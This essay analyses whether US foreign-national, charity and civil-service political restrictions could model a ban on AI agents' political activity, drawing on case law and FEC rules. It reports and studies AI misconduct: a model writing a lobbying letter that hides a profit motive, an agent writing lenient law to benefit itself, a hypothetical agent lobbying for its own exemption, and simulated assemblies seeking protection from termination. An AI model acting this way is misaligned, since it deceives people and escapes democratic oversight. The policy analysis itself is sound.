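# Foreign-national, charity and civil-service rules as models for barring AI political activity

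## What would it mean to bar an AI from politics?

United States law bars several kinds of actor from parts of political life. Foreign nationals may not spend money on elections. Tax-exempt charities may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. Federal employees may vote and hold political opinions, but Congress has barred them from certain partisan activities. A legislature that wanted to keep AI agents out of politics could use any of these restrictions as a template. No legislature appears to have done so yet.

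Lazar and Cuéllar's *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes AI agents as computer systems that independently pursue fairly long and complex sequences of actions towards a goal, changing their plans as new information comes in. A system with a budget, an email account and an aim fits this description, while a chatbot that answers a question about tax policy hardly does. The paper also separates task-autonomy (finishing an assigned task without supervision) from role-autonomy (choosing the tasks as well). Much of the difficulty with a political ban arises between the two, when a person has set a broad aim and the system works out for itself that politics is one way to serve it.

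### Giving, spending, arguing and lobbying

"Politics" is too loose a word to build a ban on, and American law breaks it into smaller pieces.

A *contribution* is money, or anything else of value, that someone gives to a candidate, a party or a political committee (an organisation that raises and spends money on elections) to influence an election. A dentist makes a contribution if she sends $200 to a Senate candidate or lends the campaign an office for free. An *independent expenditure* is spending that urges a candidate's election or defeat without any coordination with a campaign. The dentist makes one if she pays for a billboard reading "Vote out Senator Smith" without consulting any campaign. If she had planned the billboard with Smith's opponent, the law would treat its cost as a contribution to the opponent.

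The billboard is also *express advocacy*, a message that urges people to vote for or against an identified candidate. *Issue advocacy*, such as "This bill will close rural clinics," argues about policy without asking for a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), federal campaign finance law generally leaves issue advocacy alone. The law covers calls to elect or defeat a federal candidate, requests for political funds, and electioneering communications, which are certain ads that refer to a federal candidate in the period before an election but do not ask for a vote.

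*Lobbying* is trying to influence legislation. It is direct when the dentist asks a senator's aide for a change to the clinics bill, and grassroots when her professional association asks its members to call their senators. A grassroots message and an issue ad can be identical, so a thirty-second video may fall outside election law and still count against a charity's lobbying allowance.

Each template covers a different selection of these activities, for a different reason. Foreign nationals are restricted as outsiders, because the choice of a government belongs to the members of the political community. Charities are restricted because they are subsidised, and Congress has chosen not to let tax relief pay for their politics. Federal employees are restricted as servants of the state under the Hatch Act of 1939. *The Politics of AI* (Bauer, 2026) describes the Act's overriding concern as an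 executive branch that can work competently and impartially, free of political pressure. These reasons were not framed with software in mind, so applying any of them to an AI agent requires an argument that the agent is enough like an outsider, a subsidised body or a civil servant.

### Agents and the law that binds them

One reason for such a ban, which has little to do with elections, is that AI agents may come to help write, argue for and apply the rules that bind them.

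Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, sorts the legal roles that advanced agents could take on. They are already subjects of law in practice, though not legal persons, because they can do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. They will be consumers of law when they sign contracts or go to court, and producers and enforcers of law when they draft statutes, write judicial opinions or decide whom to fine. Problems arise when one system holds several of these roles, because an agent with influence over the rules that apply to it has, in Kolt's words, "the opportunity to write its own law". Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones leniently, to clear the way for its own online transactions. The small number of leading models makes this problem worse, because agents that look unrelated may run on the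 same model, whose leanings could then affect both a bill and the judgment that interprets it.

Kolt's real-world example is the "constitution" of Claude, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Its listed authors include five employees and several Claude models, and the models wrote first drafts of some of the text. This shows a system helping to write its own rules, but it is weak evidence of self-dealing because, as Kolt points out, the company invited the models to contribute and no scheming was involved.

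In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models play the members of 40 constitutional assemblies for an imaginary community of AI agents. All 40 assemblies prohibited "digital slavery". Protection against arbitrary termination and a guaranteed minimum of computing power were also among the most common provisions. Provisions about humans did not appear when the prompt left them out. But a request for a constitution for AI agents more or less invites this result, so we can learn little from the experiment about what an agent would seek unprompted. Ricaud and Galushko were mainly struck by how far the drafts recombined familiar human law, and they concluded that the models could assist human lawmakers but not replace them.

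*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early warning about AI lobbying. Nay gave a November 2022 OpenAI model the title and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right for 75.1% of 485 such pairs. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, and the model's immediate predecessor scored 52.2%. When the model judged a bill relevant, it also wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, warmly supported a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which a drug company would normally oppose. Nay then added an instruction to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to hide that motive. The new letter asked the negotiators to take research and development costs into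 account, and presented this as a matter of fairness.

The model did only four points better than always answering "no", and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Nay's argument has held up better than the numbers. Nay argues that law is the only democratically made record of what a society values, and that developers could use it to teach AI systems how to behave. If AI systems start to shape the law, that record no longer comes from outside them, and the teaching becomes circular. This could happen without any AI having hidden goals. Firms have an incentive to review the automated letters less and less, and policy could drift unintentionally away from anything human lobbyists would have asked for. Nay also saw a benefit that a complete ban would eliminate, because cheap lobbying might help nonprofits and private citizens who cannot afford human lobbyists. Nay wanted AI to stop short of making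 law, but left open where a helpful tool becomes a participant.

That boundary has become harder to find. KJZZ (2024) reported that an Arizona law regulating deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of people) was possibly the first enacted law both to regulate AI and to have been written with its help. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes congressional aides who draft amendments with chatbots. House guidance rules out AI for "finalizing" legislation but allows it to help with the writing. One aide pasted a chatbot's reply, including the time stamp, into the summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill. The chatbots come from companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Vermont legislator Monique Priestley worried that such a company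 could bias its model's drafting towards its own interests. She was surprised, though, that the models did supply evidence of AI's dangers when she asked about them.

Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to write the boundary into the state constitution. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws* (2026) reports that she plans to introduce an amendment on December 7 that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making. Nay left the same question open, and under Krell's amendment a law's validity would depend on the answer.

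A ban on political activity by AI agents would not cover two other things often called "AI in politics". The first is the AI industry's political donations, which come from companies and people. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The second is advertising made with AI, because using AI to make an ad does not mean that an AI agent decided to run it. Campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on 220 such ads by October 11, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026).

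### Eight things an agent could do with $50,000

Take a software company that has given its AI agent $50,000 and told it to protect the company's interests. The state legislature is considering a bill that would restrict AI agents, and an election is near. Nobody has mentioned politics to the agent. It could:

1. donate to a candidate who opposes the bill, which is a contribution;
2. buy an ad urging people to vote for that candidate, which is express advocacy and, without coordination, an independent expenditure;
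3. buy an ad that attacks the bill and asks for no vote, which is issue advocacy, and grassroots lobbying as well if it tells viewers to call their legislators;
4. write to a legislator to ask for a "no", which is direct lobbying;
5. draft an amendment that exempts agents like itself, and send it to the committee;
6. advise a political committee on where to spend its own money;
7. pay a person to do any of these things;
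8. persuade people in conversation, for instance customers who ask it about the bill.

The donation, the ads and the hired helper require money. A rule about spending would miss the letter, the amendment, the advice and the conversations, which cost almost nothing but may well matter more. Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that AI agents will have their largest effects on democracy through elections, because votes are hard to change and a tool that helps one side this year will help the other side next time. Drafting the amendment would only copy what human lobbyists do. Legal experts told NPR that interest groups often write bills that legislators adopt with few changes.

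The example is also awkward because both the agent and the company plausibly have a stake in the bill. An observer who saw only the letter to the legislator could not tell whose interest it served, or whether anyone at the company had read it.

### Federal law as it stands

When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the field in September 2024, no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in political campaigns, and campaigns were generally free to choose their own technology. Federal law required campaign ads to say who was responsible for them, whether or not they used AI, but did not require them to mention AI.

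In 2023 Public Citizen, an advocacy group, petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member agency that enforces campaign finance law, to declare that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI-made ads. The commissioners deadlocked on a first petition in June and opened a second to public comment in August. In September 2024 they declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban is "technology neutral" and already covers AI-made material. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the ban applies to candidates and their agents and, in a separate provision, to any person. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of a person with authority to act for another, and the ban treats software only as a tool that people use.

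On that approach, the law would treat the agent's donation as the software company's own. If the candidate were running for Congress, the donation would probably already be illegal, since corporations generally may not contribute directly to federal candidates, as Bauer notes. If the candidate were running for the state legislature, state law would mostly determine whether the donation was legal. Federal campaign finance law generally would not cover the ad about the bill, no matter who had thought of it. These conclusions are inferred from rules written for people and organisations, and no court or agency appears to have applied those rules to an AI agent that picked the candidate itself. Whether the First Amendment protects an agent's messages is also unsettled.

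Walker (2026) reported in October, in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, that Congress had still set no federal standard even for campaign deepfakes, while about 31 states regulated them. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers, divides the state laws into those that require a label, prohibit deceptive impersonation, or let people sue over the use of their face or voice. The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July, also targets fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates and committees, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). Because these measures regulate what an ad contains, an AI agent could plan, buy and place an honest ad entirely on its own and comply with practically all of them, as long as it added a label where the state requires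 one.

The FEC could not fill the gap either. Most commissioners in 2024 seemed to think that they lacked the authority for broader AI rules, and any rule needs four votes. By October 2026 the commission had only two members left, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). By early December it had been unable to meet for 19 months, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The same commission enforces the ban on foreign nationals' election spending, so unless Congress chose another enforcer, enforcing a copy of that ban for AI agents would initially fall to an agency that cannot meet.

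## What does the foreign-national ban forbid, and would it fit AI?

Congress built the ban on foreign money in stages. In 1966 it prohibited agents of foreign governments and organisations from contributing to candidates, and in 1974 it extended the prohibition to all foreign citizens except permanent residents. Foreigners could still give "soft money" to political parties, outside the rules on contributions to candidates. A Senate committee that investigated the 1996 elections found that some foreigners had used such gifts to buy access to officials. It also found that the Chinese government had tried to influence American elections, partly by financing campaigns. In 2002 Congress passed the present version, which also covers gifts to parties and independent spending. Kavanaugh (2011) recounts this history in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, the decision that upheld the ban.

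### The statute and the regulation

The U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* (52 U.S.C. 30121) bars foreign nationals from giving or promising money or any "other thing of value", directly or indirectly, in connection with a federal, state or local election. They also may not give to a party committee, make independent expenditures or pay for electioneering communications. Nobody may solicit, accept or receive a banned gift from them.

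"Foreign national" covers foreign governments, foreign parties, and companies and associations that are organised under foreign law or have their main place of business abroad. It also covers any individual who is not a US citizen (dual citizens count as citizens), a US national or a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder). A Canadian engineer on a work visa may not give $20 to a candidate for city council, but if she gets a green card, she may give as much as a citizen.

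The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.20, repeats the statute's bans and adds rules for the people around the foreign national, and these additions matter more for AI. Under the text in eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, nobody may knowingly give "substantial assistance" to a banned contribution or expenditure. The FEC's guide *Foreign nationals* (2017) explains this as active involvement meant to help the transaction succeed, including acting as a go-between. In one case, a law firm agreed to pay a civil penalty after people at the firm took part in conversations with a foreign national and his agents, and he went on to donate to state and local candidates.

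A person who accepts foreign money breaks the rule only by acting "knowingly", but the regulation defines that word broadly. It covers recipients who know facts that would make a reasonable person think a foreign source substantially probable, and recipients who know facts that would make a reasonable person inquire but fail to do so. The regulation lists four such facts: a foreign passport, a foreign address, a foreign bank and residence abroad. Obtaining a copy of the donor's valid US passport counts as sufficient inquiry, unless the recipient actually knows that the money is foreign. A campaign treasurer who doubts a contribution has ten days to return or deposit it. If the treasurer deposits it, the committee has thirty days from receiving the money to confirm that it is legal or refund it.

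Under the decision-participation rule, paragraph (i) of the same regulation, a foreign national may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" anyone else's decisions about election spending or about running a political committee. The rule applies even if all the money is American. The FEC enforced it against the US subsidiary of a foreign company. The directors, all but one of them foreign, had voted to set up a "contribution committee" with $50,000 of the company's money and made the only non-foreign director its sole member. The FEC treated the committee's contributions to state and local candidates as illegal because foreign directors had helped decide to create and fund it. The company and the foreign directors paid a penalty.

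Foreign ownership alone does not keep an American company out of politics. The owner may control the rest of the company's business, but not its election spending. The FEC let two wholly owned US subsidiaries of the energy company TransCanada donate in state and local elections because the money came from their own American operations and citizens or permanent residents would make every decision about it. Only one of the three directors of another company, Extendicare, was a US citizen, but it could still set up a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives to candidates, because a separate group made up only of citizens and permanent residents would run it.

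### What foreign nationals may still do

The ban applies only to elections. Foreign nationals may pay for issue advocacy, and in 1984 the FEC allowed one to fund broadcast ads about the supposed political bias of the news media because the ads mentioned no candidate, party or election. They may also lobby. Some people who work for foreign governments and other foreign interests must register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act and disclose whom they work for. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's critique of *Bluman*, the Supreme Court upheld that law's labelling rules because they added information and censored nothing.

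Foreign nationals may also volunteer for campaigns. Work that nobody pays them for does not count as a contribution, and the FEC applies this exemption to foreigners. It has allowed one foreign national to design graphics and a website for a PAC, and another to speak at a candidate's events and ask the audience for money. It also found no reason to pursue a foreign musician who performed for free at a fundraiser, where the campaign had paid for the venue, equipment and security. However, the speaker could not help manage the campaign, and the FEC noted that the musician had taken no part in campaign decisions.

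### *Bluman v. FEC*

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian, had attended law school in the United States and worked at a New York law firm on a temporary visa. He wanted to contribute to three candidates, including President Obama, and to print flyers supporting Obama to hand out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a citizen of Canada and Israel, was a medical resident at a New York hospital. She wanted to give to Republican candidates, the party's Senate campaign committee and the Club for Growth, an advocacy group. The ban applied to both of them just as it did to foreign governments. It made all of these plans illegal, including the flyers, because printing them costs money.

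They argued that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the court should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The FEC argued that a much more lenient test applied because the ban concerned foreign affairs and national security. In an opinion Brett Kavanaugh wrote before he joined the Supreme Court, the three-judge court did not decide which test applied, because it concluded that the ban would survive even strict scrutiny.

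Kavanaugh relied on earlier Supreme Court decisions that let governments bar foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public-school teachers, because these activities are part of democratic self-government. He argued that paying to influence voters is at least as close to self-government as supervising people on probation, so the government may also bar foreigners from financing campaigns.

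The plaintiffs reasonably replied that children, corporations and residents of other states may spend money on an election even though they cannot vote in it. Kavanaugh answered that these groups belong to the American political community and that foreigners, by definition, do not. The government's interest was in limiting participation by non-Americans, not by non-voters. He thought the exemption for permanent residents did not undermine this interest, because they have a long-term stake in the country and may serve in its armed forces. Temporary visitors, he reasoned, owe their main loyalty to another country, whose interests may compete with those of the United States.

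The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without writing an opinion. Kavanaugh's opinion for the lower court did not decide whether Congress could extend the ban to permanent residents. It also left open whether Congress could stop foreigners from lobbying or speaking about issues, and Kavanaugh added that "our holding should not be read to support such bans". He also warned that a criminal penalty requires a willful violation, so prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the law. He noted that many foreigners in the country have probably never heard of the ban on spending.

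The Knight First Amendment Institute finds the line between candidates and issues hard to defend. Voters elect candidates to carry out policies, so if paying to support a candidate is part of self-government, paying to support a policy would seem to be too. Taken to its conclusion, Kavanaugh's reasoning could justify keeping foreign money out of newspapers and films. The Institute therefore reads the decision narrowly, partly because Americans have an interest in hearing what foreigners think. Much of what an AI agent might do in politics is argue about policy. A legislature that wanted to ban such argument would find support in *Bluman*'s reasoning but could not rely on its holding.

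### Ballot measures, Ohio and Maine

States have gone further than Congress on ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law or constitutional amendment. The FEC decided in 2021 that the federal ban does not cover ballot measures, though it had found in 1989 that a foreign national could not give to a ballot committee that coordinated its work with a candidate's campaign. By September 2025 at least 20 states had banned foreign spending on ballot measures, including at least nine that year, according to *Steps to take as states expand foreign influence bans*, a guide for companies by the law firm Steptoe.

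Ohio's 2024 law is broader than the federal ban because it covers statewide ballot issues and treats permanent residents as foreign nationals. Elisa Bredendiek, a German citizen who has lived in Ohio since 2005 and teaches languages at a Cleveland high school, was one of the people who challenged it. Her American husband also sued. She earned most of the family's money, and he feared that donating from their joint account would be a crime. In *OPAWL* (FindLaw), Judge Michael Watson blocked the state from applying the law to individuals shortly before it took effect. He did not accept that people who are allowed to fight and die in the country's armed forces pose too great a risk of foreign influence to speak about Ohio politics.

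The appeals court disagreed, and Thapar (2024), in *OPAWL*, put the law back into force until the court could hear the full appeal. Thapar reasoned that the Supreme Court's cases distinguish citizens from non-citizens, and that permanent residents count as non-citizens however deep their ties. Thapar also thought that ballot measures, as direct democracy, are even closer to self-government than elections for office. In September 2025 the Sixth Circuit's *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership v. Yost* (2025) largely adopted this reasoning and reversed Watson's order. Two of the three judges wrote separately that they found the case difficult, because the Supreme Court seems to apply both a relaxed and a rigorous version of strict scrutiny, and the choice between them might decide the outcome. The court sent the challenge to the ballot-measure ban itself back to Watson.

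Watson never ruled on it. Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to Ohio’s Ban on Foreign Campaign Donations Is Dropped* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed to end the case in November 2025 and gave no reason. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, said in the Herald-Star's *Ohio’s law to ban foreign money stands* (2025) that "the litigation is over". The law is in force, and it affects more than foreigners. Belinski and Koegel (2025), two campaign-finance lawyers, point out that federal PACs that accept contributions from permanent residents, as federal law allows, can no longer take part in Ohio elections.

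Maine's law, which 86% of voters approved in 2023, has done worse. The vote followed a long fight over a power line that would carry Canadian electricity through Maine to Massachusetts. Central Maine Power and its affiliates had put nearly $73 million into political and ballot committees over a decade. A subsidiary of Hydro-Québec, which the province of Québec owns, had put in about $22 million. The law banned election and referendum spending by foreign governments and by any company in which a foreign government, or a company it controls, owns 5% or more. Central Maine Power was incorporated in Maine and had operated there for over 125 years, but a Spanish company owned most of its parent, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owned shares in both the parent and the Spanish company.

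In July 2025 the First Circuit's *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics* upheld an order keeping the whole law on hold. According to the AP, the court called the ownership rule "overly broad" because it silenced American corporations merely because foreign shareholders might try to influence them. In January 2026 Campaign Legal Center's *Amicus Brief in Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission* asked the trial court to save at least the ban on foreign governments' own spending and the related disclosure rules. In October, Erikson's *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court* (2026) reported that the trial court had granted part of the companies' request and permanently blocked important parts of the law.

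Other states' laws have had mixed results in court. A federal judge permanently blocked a Minnesota law that applied to companies with as little as 1% foreign ownership, while another let a Kansas ban on foreign money in constitutional-amendment campaigns take effect. So far, courts have been more willing to allow laws that exclude foreigners than laws that exclude American companies for having foreign shareholders. An AI rule could face similar trouble in court, because most AI agents will belong to an American person or company.

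### Putting "AI agent" in place of "foreign national"

Suppose a state or Congress copied the federal statute and regulation but replaced "foreign national" with "AI agent". No court or agency appears to have analyzed such a law, so its effects must be inferred from the wording and from how the FEC has treated people. The test case is the software company's agent, with its $50,000 and the state bill that would restrict it.

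The agent's donation to a candidate who opposes the bill (act 1) would be illegal, though perhaps not under a ban on contributions *by* AI agents. Existing law would probably treat the donation as the company's own, so the company could argue that the agent had only processed the payment. Such a ban would then rarely apply, because AI agents generally have no money of their own. The decision-participation rule would still cover the donation if the agent chose the candidate, no matter whose money it was. The same goes for the ad that urges people to vote for her (act 2). Both acts would be illegal even though the election is for a state office, because the federal ban covers state and local elections.

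The rule would be much harder to enforce against AI. A candidate would break it only by knowingly accepting the money, and the regulation's four warning signs all concern geography. A donation that an agent sends from its owner's account arrives with an American address and from an American bank. A copy of the chief executive's passport would prove that the executive is American, but not that the executive had ever heard of the candidate. A workable AI version of the rule would need different evidence, such as a signed statement from a named person who decided to donate. Kentucky and Tennessee already require something similar from donors to ballot campaigns, who must affirm that they are not foreign nationals and have not knowingly taken more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the past four years. But a state should be careful about copying the second half of that affirmation, because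 many ordinary businesses could not swear that no AI agent had earned the money they donate.

The ad that attacks the bill (act 3) would stay legal. If it named a legislator who was running for re-election, its legality would depend on the test in *Bluman*, which is whether a reasonable viewer could take the ad as anything other than an appeal to vote for or against her. If the legislature had put the restrictions to a public vote, a copy of the federal ban would still allow the ad, but a copy of Ohio's law would forbid it, even before the question had officially qualified for the ballot.

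The agent could also write to a legislator (act 4) and draft an amendment that exempts agents like itself (act 5). Neither act involves an election. Federal law regulates foreign lobbying partly through registration, and a legislature could copy this too by requiring the company to disclose that an AI agent wrote the letter and for whom. Disclosure would show the legislator where the letter came from, but it would not prevent the amendment from becoming law.

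Advising a political committee on where to spend its money (act 6) would be illegal, even if the agent gave the advice for free and the committee's human staff made the final choice. The copied rule also forbids indirect participation. This provision may have the widest effect, since it would apply to campaigns that use their own AI agents. A campaign that let an agent move its advertising money between cities every night according to the latest polls would be in roughly the same position as one that had hired a foreign strategist. A campaign manager who asked an agent to compare three budgets and then picked one might be in that position too.

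The case of the foreign directors suggests that contributions from a political fund could be illegal if the software company's agent had recommended creating the fund, even if a human employee chose every candidate. The agent would still have taken part in the decision to create it. Missouri's law on ballot measures is milder, letting foreign individuals set the overall budget of an American subsidiary as long as they do not decide on the political spending itself. An AI version could let an agent set the overall budget and leave decisions about political spending to people.

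Maine's law also had a participation test, which covered companies if a foreign government took part in their decisions about election spending. The trial judge thought at first that this came closer to the real problem than the 5% rule did. But the state's draft rules seemed to count even an unsolicited message from a foreign government as participation, so a domestic company might lose its right to spend just by receiving one. The judge found this version likely unconstitutional too. AI agents can quickly send unsolicited advice to every company in a state, so an AI ban that copied the draft rules would let anyone with an agent disqualify a rival from election spending.

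If copied for AI, the ban would therefore stop the donation, the election ad and the advice, but permit the issue ad, the letter and the amendment. This is an odd result if the worry is that AI agents will help write the rules that govern them. Lazar and Cuéllar doubted that AI agents would matter most in elections, which are all the ban covers.

### Could an AI agent volunteer?

The exemption for volunteers was written for people, and it works because one person can do only so much. A foreign student can design a few posters for a campaign. An AI agent could design thousands, answer voters' letters all night and translate the whole website into Vietnamese, and a campaign could run many copies of it at once. If this work counted as volunteering, it would be worth more to the campaign than most contributions.

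An AI agent's work for a campaign probably would not count under the volunteer exemption. The FEC describes the exemption as covering an "individual" who is "not compensated by anyone", and an AI agent is hardly an individual in the ordinary legal sense. The compensation condition is harder to apply, because nobody pays the agent a wage but somebody pays for the computers it runs on. Under existing law, the more natural view is that a company gives a campaign a thing of value when it provides free use of an AI agent it normally sells, just as if it had lent the campaign an office. This too is an inference, since the exemption does not mention software.

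The effect of a copied ban would depend largely on whether "individual" included AI agents. If the word kept its ordinary meaning, an agent's free work for a campaign would be a banned contribution, even though the FEC lets foreigners volunteer. If the legislature extended the exemption to AI agents, an agent could do $20,000 worth of work for a candidate but could not send her $20. A middle course would treat a citizen's own use of an agent as part of that citizen's volunteering, and free labour from an AI company as a gift from the company. A retired teacher could then ask an agent to help her write postcards for a school-board candidate. Because she could also ask it to write a million postcards, the rule would need some limit on scale.

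### Is an AI an outsider?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that countries should think of AI systems as immigrants. He argued that the usual worries about human immigrants, including doubts about their political loyalty, apply more clearly to "AI immigrants". If an AI agent is a newcomer whom the political community has never admitted, *Bluman*'s reasoning seems to apply directly, and the foreign-national ban looks like the natural template.

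Part of the reasoning behind the ban fits AI agents. They are not citizens, and nobody has admitted them to the political community. Kavanaugh quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said the country's founders feared foreign influence because foreigners "had no basic investment in the well-being of the country". An AI agent does not depend on local roads, schools or courts the way a resident does. Someone may have instructed it to care about them, but another instruction could change that.

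The argument from loyalty fits AI less well. Kavanaugh worried about people whose main loyalty lies with another country, and an AI agent has no country. The closest it comes to loyalty is following its owner's instructions or whatever its developer trained into it. If the owner is foreign, existing law already forbids the spending. If the owner is an American company, the agent is working for a member of the political community, because Kavanaugh counted American corporations as members. Stopping Bluman from handing out flyers silences a Canadian, but stopping the software company's agent from buying an ad may silence an American company that wanted the ad. The First Circuit objected to something similar in Maine, where the law silenced companies because their shareholders *might* have interfered.

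The analogy is therefore strongest for an agent that pursues its own political aims, or aims its developer gave it without telling the owner, and weakest for one that does exactly what its American owner asked. A donation looks the same in both cases, so a legislature would have to decide whether the risk from the first kind of agent justifies a ban that also covers the second.

The Ohio litigation suggests that a legislature could avoid some of these questions. Federal law lets permanent residents spend on elections because they have a lasting stake in the country, which raises the question of whether an AI agent could ever have one. Under Thapar's approach the answer would not matter, because eligibility depends only on citizenship. If a ban on AI agents followed this approach, legislators would not need a theory of what AI systems want or whom they serve, and the ban would still apply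 however much the systems' interests came to resemble people's.

Excluding foreigners is also easier to justify than excluding AI agents, because foreigners can usually vote in their own country and many can eventually become citizens of this one. John Gerrath, a Canadian botanist who also challenged the Ohio law, was due to become eligible for citizenship in November 2024, the month of the election. An AI agent would have no other country where it could take part in politics and no way to become a citizen, so its exclusion would be complete and permanent. This may not matter much for present systems, because it is far from clear that they have any interests that exclusion could harm.

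But suppose a later system did have interests like a human being's, perhaps because it could suffer or had plans that mattered to it. The law would decide whether people could own, copy or delete it. A common view of democracy is that those who must live under the laws should have some say in them. On this view, the ban would wrong such a system much as past laws wronged the people they kept from voting. The objection does not depend on the system being wise or benevolent, since democracies do not require that of people.

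One reply is that a ban on political spending need not leave an AI system without protection. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued for giving advanced AI systems private rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which can be granted without political rights. The law already treats foreigners this way. Kavanaugh lists more than a century of cases in which the Supreme Court protected foreign citizens' property, ordinary business and right to a fair trial, while allowing governments to keep them out of politics.

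But the reply answers only part of the objection. A legislature can repeal private rights, and an AI system that lost them could not appeal to a home government or apply for citizenship, as a foreigner at least can. How serious this is depends on which version of the ban a legislature copies. Under the federal version, the system could still argue in public, write to legislators and pay for ads about its own treatment, which is much more than most disenfranchised people have been able to do. A version that also banned lobbying and issue advocacy would remove these options and make the objection much stronger.

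AI systems can also be copied, which is a reason to bar them from voting or funding campaigns whether or not they are outsiders. A developer can run ten thousand copies of one system. If each copy had the political rights of a person, political power would go to whoever owned the most computers, even if every copy had real interests and was entirely loyal to the country.

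## What do the limits on charities forbid, and would they fit AI?

The rules for charities limit lobbying, which the foreign-national ban does not, so they are a more promising template if the worry is that AI agents will shape the laws that govern them. A foreigner who gives money to a candidate breaks the law, while a charity that does so breaks the terms of a tax benefit and mainly risks losing that benefit.

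Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts religious, educational and other charitable organisations from income tax, and their donors may deduct what they give. In return, a charity may not take part in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office. The ban is total, so a food bank that spends millions on groceries may not spend even $5 on a candidate for mayor. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added the ban in 1954, and it is usually called the Johnson Amendment. It covers more than express advocacy, because a charity may not "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign, which includes publishing or distributing statements. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also applies it to some speech by a charity's leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), a minister's endorsement counts against the church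 if made at an official church function, in a church publication or with the church's assets.

The rule on lobbying is milder. A charity may lobby, but lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities. The food bank may ask the state legislature to pay for school lunches, as long as it mostly hands out food.

### How much lobbying is "substantial"?

The tax code does not define "substantial." The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including how much money the charity spent on lobbying and how much time its staff and volunteers gave to it. The law firm Morgan Lewis finds "remarkably little guidance" on the question, although the requirement is decades old. According to MultiState, a government-relations firm, people generally take "substantial" to mean about 5% or more of a charity's activities. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its exemption and owe tax on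 all its income, plus 5% of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who approved the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption, may also owe 5% of that spending.

Charities complained that this was too vague, and in 1976 Congress gave them an alternative that counts only money. Under section 501(h), most charities can choose to have the IRS judge their lobbying by a spending test, though churches and private foundations cannot. Section 4911 sets the allowance, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

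| Charity's spending in a year | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work has a lobbying allowance of $250,000, made up of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and 5% of the remaining $500,000. It may spend the whole allowance on direct lobbying, but at most a quarter of it, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying.

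If the charity overspends, it pays a 25% tax on the excess over the total limit or the grassroots limit, whichever excess is larger. Suppose it spends $270,000 on lobbying, including $100,000 on asking the public to call legislators. It is $20,000 over the total limit and $37,500 over the grassroots limit, so it owes 25% of $37,500, or $9,375. The charity would not lose its exemption over one such year, because it risks that only if its lobbying is excessive over a four-year period.

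The scale lets small charities devote a larger share of their spending to lobbying. A charity that spends $500,000 a year may use 20% of it for lobbying, while a hospital system that spends $1 billion may use 0.1%. Congress has never raised the $1 million cap, though consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976.

A good deal of political work does not count at all. Under the text in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, a charity can do all of the following without using up any of its allowance:

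- publish nonpartisan analysis, study or research;
- give technical advice to a legislature or committee that has asked for it in writing;
- address a legislature about a decision that might affect the charity's own existence, powers, duties or tax status, which is usually called the self-defence exception;
- tell its members about a bill that directly concerns them, as long as it does not urge them to lobby;
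- contact officials outside the legislature, unless the main purpose is to influence legislation.

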